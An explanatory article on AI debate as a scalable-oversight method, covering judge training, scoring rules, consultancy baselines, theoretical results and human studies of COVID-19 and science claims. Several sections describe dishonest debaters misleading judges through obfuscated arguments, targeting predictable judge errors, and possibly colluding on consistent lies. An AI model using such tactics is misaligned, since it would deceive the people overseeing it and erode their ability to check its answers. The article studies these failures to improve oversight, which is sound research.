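# Training Judge Models on Debates to Assess Factual Claims

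## What does it mean to train a judge on debates about facts?

A judge model is a language model that reads a debate between two AI systems about a factual claim and decides whether the claim is true. Developers train it on transcripts of earlier debates, each paired with either the correct answer or a human verdict. This training is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they could not evaluate on their own.

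Factuality assessment means deciding whether a specific claim about the world is true, false or not settled by the evidence. AI systems now produce such claims much faster than anyone can check them, and some are also hard to judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) includes the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who firmly believes that masks protect against COVID-19 may still misjudge this claim, because the general belief does not settle how two kinds of mask compare. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman presented a set of harder science questions, which most scientists from neighbouring fields cannot answer even with tens of minutes and a search engine. Bowman said the goal of the research is to get correct answers from language models to factual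 questions that no human could otherwise answer.

### One claim, from debate to verdict

Rahman and colleagues printed several of their debates in full. One was about the claim that most patients who recover from the coronavirus make antibodies. The human judge first judged the claim false, with a confidence of 61 out of 100. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then argued opposite sides for three rounds. The researchers had assigned the sides and supplied a pool of web sources to cite, some accurate and some misinformation. Between rounds, the judge could question either debater but could not consult the sources.

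Debater A, arguing for the claim, cited a newspaper report that nearly everyone infected had developed antibodies, and a study suggesting that cells in the bone marrow could keep making them for decades. Debater B cited a study in which some patients had no detectable antibodies, and a World Health Organization warning that antibodies do not guarantee immunity. The judge asked whether the part about decades was accurate. In the second round, A pointed out that B's own study had found raised antibody levels in 94% of patients. B then cited a different study, in which levels halved every 73 days. Much of the rest of the debate was about how long antibodies last, which the claim does not mention.

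The judge's final verdict was "true", with a confidence of 85. It wrote that A was convincing and that it made sense for recovering patients to build up antibodies. The ground truth, which is the correct label established independently of the debate, is used only after the judge has given its verdict. In this case the label was also "true", and it came from a dataset whose compilers had checked claims against scientific journal articles.

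Debater B, who was arguing the wrong side, supplied the most useful number in this exchange. B cited the 94% study as evidence of inconsistency, and B's opponent used the same figure to argue the opposite. A lone adviser could have kept the emphasis on the exceptions. The judge's written reason is less encouraging, because half of it is about what seemed plausible anyway, which a person could have said without reading a debate.

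Debate protocols differ. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge decided when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round. The software highlighted word-for-word quotations from the source text, so the judge knew that at least those were genuine. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave each debater exactly three turns and asked for no more than 100 words a turn. Both debaters wrote at the same time because earlier experiments had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

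### Scoring the verdicts

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. It is easy to understand but ignores confidence, so a judge who is 51% sure of an answer gets the same credit as one who is 99% sure of it. That difference matters a good deal for oversight. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, said one goal was a judge calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes.

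Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. The human judges in the experiments of Michael and colleagues were overconfident at the top of the scale. When they were at least 95% confident after a debate between people, they were right 88% of the time. A well-calibrated judge can still be uninformative. If half the claims in a set are true, a judge who answers "50%" to all of them is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the true claims from the false ones. Something similar happened in the same experiments, where debates between AI systems produced the best-calibrated credences when the researchers counted every turn, apparently because so many of those credences were between 50% and 60%.

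The Brier score takes both things into account. Write the judge's credence, the probability the judge gives to the claim being true, as a number between 0 and 1. Write the outcome as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score is the average squared gap between the two, and lower is better. Suppose two judges each assess one true claim and one false claim:

- Credences of 0.9 and 0.6: (0.1² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.185
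- Credences of 0.9 and 0.9: (0.1² + 0.9²) / 2 = 0.41

Both judges called both claims true, so both have an accuracy of 50%, but the second scores worse because it was sure about the false claim. Answering 0.5 every time gives a squared gap of 0.25, so that value separates credences that carry information from those that would mislead anyone who relied on them. If the judge's confidence in the antibody debate is treated as a probability, its credence in the claim rose from 0.39 to 0.85 and the squared gap fell from 0.37 to 0.02.

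A judge also can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. Suppose the judge believes a claim with probability q and reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p = q. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges with another proper rule, the base-2 logarithm of the credence on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Its penalty for confident errors is far larger. A judge who gives the right answer a 1% chance loses about 6.6 points, compared with 1 point for a judge who gives it 50%, whereas a single Brier term can never exceed 1.

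### Consultancy

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In the original version, they also doubled the adviser's length limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

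Consultancy was designed as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. It might then drift into defending wrong answers, which an adviser in a consultancy does deliberately when ordered to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

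Michael and colleagues used people in every role and asked questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Consultancy advisers defending the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of their sessions. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. With no opponent to present that evidence, the judge had to find the right question alone. In the COVID-19 study, judges' Brier scores averaged 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The consultancy score is worse than they would have got by answering 50% every time.

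But the adviser in consultancy is right only half the time, which makes it a harsh stand-in for a real assistant. The inventors of consultancy conceded that a model trained on human feedback may be right more often. When debate beats consultancy, the result shows that an opponent protects the judge against a bad adviser, but not that two debaters serve a person better than one assistant that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses this criticism and some less harsh baselines. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. In double consultancy, the judge hears an adviser for each side, but the advisers do not reply to each other, which helps to separate the value of rebuttal from the value of hearing both cases. The study that introduced double consultancy found it to be the strongest baseline it tested.

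None of these baselines measures what the judge knew beforehand, so the antibody judge had to give a verdict before reading anything, and some researchers add a condition with no arguments. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate both with consultancy and with a judge who sees only the answer.

### Three things called debate

The word "debate" covers several different procedures in AI research, and a result about one of them may say little about the others.

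In the safety literature, training a judge on debates most often means training the debaters. Two models argue, a judge gives a verdict, and the verdict becomes the reward. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a scheme in which, if the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A receives a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. Over many debates the models get better at winning, and researchers hope they also get more honest. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a recent project of this kind, in which training updates only the debaters, not the judge. The project assumes that a developer has already prepared the judge, perhaps by fine-tuning it to agree with people on a small collection of transcripts.

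In other work, "debate" means a discussion with no judge, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers, and revise until they agree or run out of rounds. Quanta Magazine reports a 2023 study in which copies of a language model became more accurate this way. *SLMJury* (2026) applies the method to grading. Three models give separate verdicts on a student model's answer, then criticise and refine them for up to five rounds. This can improve an answer, but no model is assigned to defend the other side, so if all the models share a mistake, the procedure gives none of them a reason to challenge it.

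To train a judge model on debates, researchers have it read a transcript and give a credence, then adjust its weights to bring that credence closer to a target. The target may be the correct answer or the credence that a human judge gave. The debaters can stay fixed, although researchers often train both. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a project that trained a calibrated judge model as well as debaters.

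When the judge and the debaters both change, it takes care to tell which one caused a gain. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan tested successive versions of a judge on the same range of debaters. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on questions outside the training set had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, went from 67.2% to 67.0%. The fairly small improvement in the first judge therefore came from reading debates better, not from learning answers during training.

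### Where the idea came from

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI agents and a human judge. The agents state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, based their hopes for the method on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

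The original debate proposal already included machine judges. The paper's only experiment used an image classifier as the judge. Two agents competed to convince it which handwritten digit a picture showed, and it could see only the few pixels they revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. For debates in ordinary language, Irving and colleagues expected human time to be scarce, so they suggested training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it decide most debates. They thought this predictor could be less capable than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers could test the predictor by showing it and a person the same debate and comparing their verdicts.

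Language models of that period could not argue well enough for a realistic test of the idea. The first came in 2023 from a group at New York University (NYU) and Anthropic, whose agenda narrowed the original game. Debates would concern questions with two possible answers, and debaters would have to back their claims with evidence that the judge could check. The judge would train on questions with known answers, and could decline to decide if neither side had made a full case. Letting the judge decline made the plan less ambitious than the 2018 version, but would lead to fewer confident mistakes.

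The NYU experiments relied mainly on human debaters, most of them students from the university's debate team. When GPT-4 debated instead, the researchers detected no advantage for debate over consultancy. Michael and colleagues nevertheless proposed having skilled human judges, who are not experts in the subject, decide debates on a wide range of questions. Their judgments would train an AI judge, which would then train AI debaters. People would keep correcting the AI judge as the debaters improved and the subjects changed.

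The plan depends on a judge trained on subjects people can check also judging well on subjects they can't. The 2023 work did not test this. Training a judge requires answers or verdicts, and people need the judge most on subjects where they have neither. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described this transfer to subjects that are "significantly harder and more alien" as one of the big assumptions behind the agenda, and called it an open question.

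## Why might a debate let a judge decide what it cannot check?

A large claim usually depends on smaller ones. A judge who can't assess the large claim may still be able to assess one of the smaller claims, if someone picks the right one. In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, the opponent picks it, because they win by finding a weak point.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Neither agent lists the beaches, the temperatures or the merits of Hawaii, and an agent who switches to a new answer halfway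 through loses. The full reason for the right answer includes every relevant point and counterpoint, but the judge sees only one path through them. Similarly, a game of Go follows only one path through the possible moves. A novice can't tell whether an opening move is good but can count the score at the end, and the result of a game between two strong players is evidence about whether their opening moves were good.

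### One path through a thousand claims

Suppose a claim is true only if two smaller claims are both true, each of those depends on two more, and so on for ten levels. This tree has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims at the bottom, called leaves. A judge who spent five minutes on each leaf would need about 85 hours to check them all.

In a debate, Alice asserts the top claim and the two below it, and Bob says which of the two is false. Alice then defends that claim by splitting it into two more. After ten choices they reach a single leaf, which the judge checks in five minutes. If the top claim is false, at least one of the two claims below it is false, and Bob picks a false one. He does the same at every level, reaches a false leaf and wins. If the top claim is true, all the leaves are true and Bob loses whichever path he takes. Doubling the depth to twenty levels would give more than a million leaves but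 add only ten choices.

The debate works here almost entirely because Bob knows where to look. If only one of the 1,024 leaves is false, a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are up to some very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

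### The PSPACE result and its assumptions

To find out how far this could go in principle, the 2018 paper replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent gives it a proposed solution to check, it can decide problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

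A second agent extends this further. Write q for the question, x for Alice's statement, y for Bob's reply and H for the judge's verdict. Alice wins under optimal play if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that there is some statement x for which H accepts Alice's case whatever reply y Bob gives. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as the process involves no chance.

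The researchers described this as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes both agents play optimally, which would take unlimited computing power for problems this hard. It also assumes that the judge is right about the last step and that the question breaks down into steps the judge can check.

Suppose the judge is wrong about one leaf in ten of the ten-level tree. If the errors are unrelated to the path Bob takes, the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, because the judge checks only one leaf. A judge who instead had to approve all 1,024 leaves before accepting the top claim would almost never accept a true one, since the chance of making no mistake is 0.9¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁷.

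But Bob chooses the path. When the claim is true, the judge will wrongly call about 102 leaves false, and Bob has to reach only one of them. If he can predict which leaves those are, he can win almost every debate about a true claim. Even if the judge were wrong about only one leaf in a hundred, Bob would have about ten to choose from. So the judge's average error rate matters less than whether a debater can find the errors.

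People's errors are often predictable. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes. They suggested, among other things, a majority vote among several judges. Three judges with independent errors would cut the error rate on a leaf from 10% to 2.8%, but judges who share a false belief don't make independent errors. Experiments have since measured how people with strong prior beliefs respond to debates.

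### Claims about the world

Unlike prime counting, factual claims seldom split neatly into parts that end in something anyone can verify. In the antibody debate, a judge with access to the sources could confirm that the study reports the 94% figure. To check more than that, the judge would have to ask whether the laboratory test was sound and whether the patients were typical, and would eventually have to take someone's word for it.

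Irving and colleagues noted that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. Debate works only when the evidence that agents reveal to the judge can't be a lie. For many factual claims, the last thing the agents can reveal is a source, and the judge has to decide whether to trust it. People's trust in sources varies with their prior beliefs, so a debater could also predict the judge's mistakes about which sources to trust.

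Statistical claims are somewhat easier to split into smaller claims. The average over 1,024 patients is the average of the results for two equal halves, so choosing one half ten times leads to a single patient's record. The agents would have to compute the average for each subset, and the judge would have to understand how they had defined the subsets. This could expose an arithmetic mistake, but it wouldn't show whether the researchers had recruited the wrong patients.

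The original rules also work poorly when a claim rests on many pieces of evidence. A debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others are sound. That makes sense for a proof, which fails if any step is wrong, but a claim supported by twelve studies may well hold up without two of them. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They wanted experiments on this before relying on it, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

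For claims that the evidence doesn't settle, the judge was meant to reward an agent who admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. The opponent would then have to produce something that settles the question. Developers would notice if agents pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might miss a confident answer to an unanswerable question if the opponent couldn't win by pointing out that nobody could answer it.

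### Flaws that neither side can find

In the ten-level tree, Bob always knew which half was false, but in December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that real debaters often don't. They had run debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

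A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no published method can find its factors in a feasible time. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split the chosen range again, and the honest debater still can't tell which half contains a factor. If the honest debater has to guess at each of ten splits, and only one of the final statements is false, he reaches it in 1 debate out of 1,024. In all the others, the judge checks a true statement and the false claim wins.

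Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to recognise it. The physics arguments worried them more. A dishonest debater builds one by picking a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected false statements to build on.

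Honest arguments can be long too, so distrusting long arguments would not solve the problem. Two honest physics arguments each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree drawn. To favour the honest side at a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. They also pointed out that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check. The expert's confidence may come from years of seeing similar cases. This seriously limits debate about factual claims, since much of what specialists know about medicine or engineering is of this kind.

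### Two attempts at a repair

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many, and the judge makes only a fixed number of judgements. The protocols also work for processes that involve chance, unlike the 2018 method for simulations.

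Some debate protocols avoid obfuscation by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, leaving no hidden branches. A debater defending a large piece of software, for example, would have to document how and why every part of it works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that a person can judge may be far too long to write, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

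Prover-estimator debate returns to splitting claims into parts, but the opponent no longer has to find the false one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, splits a claim, and Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and they repeat the process on that part. She earns a reward when the next set of probabilities contradicts the last one in the direction she named. In the final round, human judgement replaces Bob's next estimate.

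Suppose Alice splits a claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 75% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by 0.25. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to at most 0.0625. So she gains little by hiding it, and she also loses part of an initial reward that depends on whether her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. But the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so the splits have to be small.

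But Bob can also defeat a good argument by doubting many of its parts at once. An honest prover is sure of winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose two-thirds of the studies do. Overturning a quarter of these favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would be just enough to remove the majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, but the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 1,024 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,024, because a 1 in 1,024 chance of error at each step can be enough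 to make failure certain.

Arranging that chain as the ten-level tree reduces ρ to 2 at each split, but the debate still takes a lot of computation. An honest prover is guaranteed an expected reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) for a tree of depth d, which here is 1/2,048. Bob's estimates must be more precise than that for the reward to separate honest provers from dishonest ones, and the bound on his computation grows with the square of the precision. That precision alone puts the bound above four million operations, so it would be easier to check all 1,024 leaves.

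This protocol therefore suits many factual claims better than the original, since a claim that rests on many independent pieces of evidence is stable. The protocol would fail to establish a true claim whose only available argument is unstable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept as the safer error. Their July 2026 version also corrects a mistake in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. Both repairs still assume that the human judgement at the end is correct. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover.

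### Can a model learn what a debate can certify?

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but developers have to find them by training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) asked when that is possible. In their model, a proposer answers a stream of questions and defends each answer against a responder. After each debate, both learn only the judge's verdict, never the right answer. At the start, they don't know which arguments will convince the judge.

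One of their examples is a single yes-or-no question, asked repeatedly. The proposer can choose between two arguments. The first leads the judge to the right verdict whatever the responder says, while the second makes the verdict depend on the responder's reply. A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the responder then concedes, the judge upholds the wrong answer, the proposer has no reason to change, and the mistake repeats forever. If the responder always objects, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average over the whole run.

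The usual goal of losing as few debates as possible in the worst case gives the responder no reason to object, because in the worst case it loses every debate whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues propose minimising regret instead, which for the responder means counting only the losses it could have avoided. But in another of their examples, opposed debaters who minimise regret can still get half the questions wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They recommend more work on training debaters to cooperate.

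In 2018 Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty, but warned that without an independent definition of honesty, the agents could agree on a consistent set of lies. The new model rules this out by assuming that its cooperating debaters want to make as few mistakes as possible. Developers don't know how to guarantee that motive in a real system, which is why they wanted opposing debaters.

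The finding about judge errors is more worrying for oversight, because when feedback comes from debates, even a low rate of wrong verdicts can leave a model wrong much more often than its judge. Suppose a learner would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but the judge gives k wrong verdicts. For some problems, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to k times d, however the debaters learn. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the mistakes beyond k grow more slowly than k does.

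Lechner and colleagues also think that AI systems' main advantage over people will probably be facts they have learned about the world that people haven't, rather than raw computing power. If so, the PSPACE result describes the less important case. The harder case is a model that knows something from data, like the expert who can't write out the argument.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning about superintelligent AI. Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence. Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected this problem to be beyond current human institutions, or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

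Yudkowsky's opening objection was about institutions, so a better debate protocol alone wouldn't answer it. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote, argues that debate could give AI systems the right training goal if researchers also solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, obtain good human input, and can guarantee that training explores enough strategies. For systems to actually pursue that goal, they would need continued training while in use, and the sketch claims this would be enough only in low-stakes settings.

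## Does debate help people judge disputed factual claims?

The safety case for debate depends on good human input, and people usually already have opinions about disputed claims. Two studies have measured how much a debate between AI systems helps such people. Rahman and colleagues chose judges with strong views about COVID-19, half of them sceptics. Carro and colleagues used topics that few people know much about, and balanced their judges so that about half started with a false idea of the topic. In both studies, judges were right more often after a debate than before it, while those who heard a single adviser did not improve. But the gains were modest, and some of the comparisons are weaker than they appear from the headline figures.

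### Judges and claims in the COVID-19 study

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The survey asked where the virus came from, whether vaccines were safe and effective, and whether masks worked. After discarding unclear or inconsistent answers, the researchers chose 68 judges, 34 with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics. They counted people as sceptics if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

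The researchers chose claims where both answers would seem believable to a non-expert, existing beliefs would probably sway the first judgment, and reliable sources could settle the matter. They excluded vague claims, claims whose wording gave away the answer, and outdated claims, such as case counts. GPT-4o then matched claims to the survey questions, so that each judge assessed up to 15 claims related to subjects they had already given an opinion on.

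The study tested people with strong general beliefs, but those beliefs didn't always favour one answer. For example, one claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and it is hard to see what a sceptic's views on masks or vaccines would imply about that.

Each session took about 11 minutes and followed the same steps as the antibody debate. The judge had to write a comment of at least 50 characters in every round. Consultancy sessions ran the same way, but with one adviser.

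### Accuracy before and after

In the first version of the paper, where people judged only COVID-19 claims, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Each method had 448 sessions, so judges gave 31 more correct verdicts after the debates than before them, and 6 fewer after the consultancies.

A net gain of 31 is unlikely to be luck. By the usual test, a net gain is statistically significant if it is more than about twice the square root of the number of verdicts that changed. Even if judges had changed 250 of their 448 verdicts, the square root would be 15.8 and the gain would just about pass. However, the test assumes that verdicts are independent, and each judge gave about nine, so the real margin of error is somewhat wider.

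The version Rahman and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025 adds human verdicts on climate claims. Across COVID-19 and climate claims, debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points. The gap on COVID-19 claims in the first version was 10 points, so the advantage on climate claims was probably nearer 4. The debate judges already had about 2 of those 10 points before anyone had read an argument.

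A bigger problem with the comparison to consultancy is that the researchers didn't assign people to the two formats at random. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. So the debate judges were probably more careful than the consultancy group as a whole, and they had already had some practice. Both could raise accuracy after debates even if the format made no difference. The gain from before to after a debate is less affected, since it compares each judge with themselves, but less careful readers might gain less.

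The debaters arguing for the truth also had better material. The researchers took the top 15 results of a web search for each claim and had GPT-4o expand the snippets into longer texts for the debaters to cite. Accurate sources were plentiful, but finding misinformation often required a targeted search of unreliable sites. A judge who recognised the name of a journal or newspaper could use it as a clue to which side was right. The honest debater would not have this advantage on a question that nobody has yet answered.

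### Mainstream and sceptical judges

The conference version gives a benefit of up to 15.2 points for mainstream judges on COVID-19 claims and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. These figures are gaps between debate and consultancy, so they don't show that sceptics became 4.7 points more accurate after reading debates. They average about 10 points, which matches the overall gap.

The smaller figure, the 4.7-point gap among sceptics, is also uncertain. Sceptics judged 216 debates and 221 consultancies, so the standard error of the gap (the typical size of a chance difference) is between 4 and 5 points. The gap could therefore easily be luck. The gap among mainstream judges is more than three standard errors, so it is much harder to dismiss as luck, although the problem of how the researchers picked the debate judges still applies.

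Rahman and colleagues also compared mainstream judges with sceptics directly, using the odds of a correct verdict (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The odds for mainstream judges were 0.70 times those for sceptics after consultancy (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.10) and 1.10 times those for sceptics after debate (0.71 to 1.71). These intervals are the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data. Both include 1, which would mean no difference between the groups.

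Mainstream judges seem to have gained more from debate than sceptics did mainly because they had done worse with a lone adviser. They didn't clearly outperform sceptics when the adviser had an opponent. This explanation is tentative, because the test of whether the format's effect depended on the judge's beliefs gave a p-value of 0.13. That means a result at least this extreme would occur 13% of the time if the effect didn't depend on beliefs, and researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

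Mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate after debates, which may be the more useful finding for oversight. If this holds up, a developer who collects verdicts on a disputed subject could worry less about which side the judges started on. However, the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable difference.

### Judges talked out of the truth

A persuasive debater can talk a judge out of a correct answer. Rahman and colleagues concluded that debate reduced these reversals. The net changes are consistent with that conclusion. After consultancies, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right by 6, whereas after debates, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by 31. But net changes don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction. For example, if debates corrected 60 wrong verdicts, they must also have changed 29 right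 ones to wrong.

Judges' confidence improved more than their accuracy did. Their average Brier score was 0.104 better after debates than after consultancies, and it is possible to work out roughly how much of that difference comes from getting more answers right. Suppose a judge is right with probability a and gives every verdict a confidence of exactly a. The expected Brier score is then

a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a² = a(1 − a)

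This comes to 0.210 with the debate judges' accuracy and 0.240 with the consultancy judges' accuracy. Higher accuracy therefore explains about 0.03 of the difference, and the remaining 0.07 comes from less misplaced confidence. People were often sure of wrong answers after consultancies. Having an opposing debater seems to have made them more cautious, or at least cautious about the answers that warranted it.

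The debate judges scored 0.231, slightly worse than the 0.210 they would have scored by stating 70% confidence every time.

The arguments were mostly about evidence. Two language models labelled the persuasion strategies in the transcripts, and both detected the use of conflicting evidence for 67% of the claims in debates, compared with 43% to 56% in consultancies. Rapport-building and storytelling were rare. Advisers on the wrong side appealed to critical thinking somewhat more often than advisers on the right side.

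### A test on unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues wanted claims outside most people's knowledge, so they chose 10 scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things). For each topic, they wrote 10 pairs of statements, one true and one false. They designed each pair so that a false general belief would lead people towards the false statement. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to believe that US policy on such aircraft in the 1970s was about exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market.

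Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each argued for one of the two statements. Each had to stay consistent with the general belief behind its statement, so the debater on the wrong side had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. This kept the debaters from drifting towards the same position in different words. The 507 participants all spoke English as a first language. Unlike the COVID-19 judges, each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

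The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Condition | Judges | Right at first | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | |
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 45 (50.6%) | 52 (58.4%) | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) | 79 (62.2%) |
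| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) | 60 (57.1%) |

The debate group must have had 92 judges. No smaller group can produce 57.61%, and the next size that fits, 184, would bring the total well above 507 participants. The counts in the table add up to 493, which leaves 14 participants unaccounted for.

Carro and colleagues report the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.028 after a correction for running many tests. That result compares the judges with their own starting point. It doesn't compare them with guessing. If all 92 judges had tossed a coin, about 46 would have been right, with a standard deviation of

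√(92 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.8

The judges gave 53 correct verdicts, 7 more than the 46 expected from guessing, a difference of 1.46 standard deviations. Judges who guessed would land at least this far from half, in either direction, about one time in seven (p ≈ 0.14). The 95% confidence interval for the group's accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%. A study would need around 340 judges to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 57.6% from guessing.

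This group started at 41.3% accuracy, probably by chance, since the other four groups began between 50% and 52%. A debate that confused people into answering at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50%, and that rise is more than half of the reported gain.

People in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and gave a verdict before any discussion began, so they can be combined with the debate group. Of the resulting 324 people, 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right after it. Guessing would produce about 162 correct answers with a standard deviation of 9, so 190 is 3.1 standard deviations above chance (p ≈ 0.002). This slightly overstates the evidence, since the 127 people in the human discussions worked in groups and their verdicts may not be fully independent. Still, the combined results are reasonable evidence that debate brought people above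 chance, with a gain of about 10 points instead of 16.

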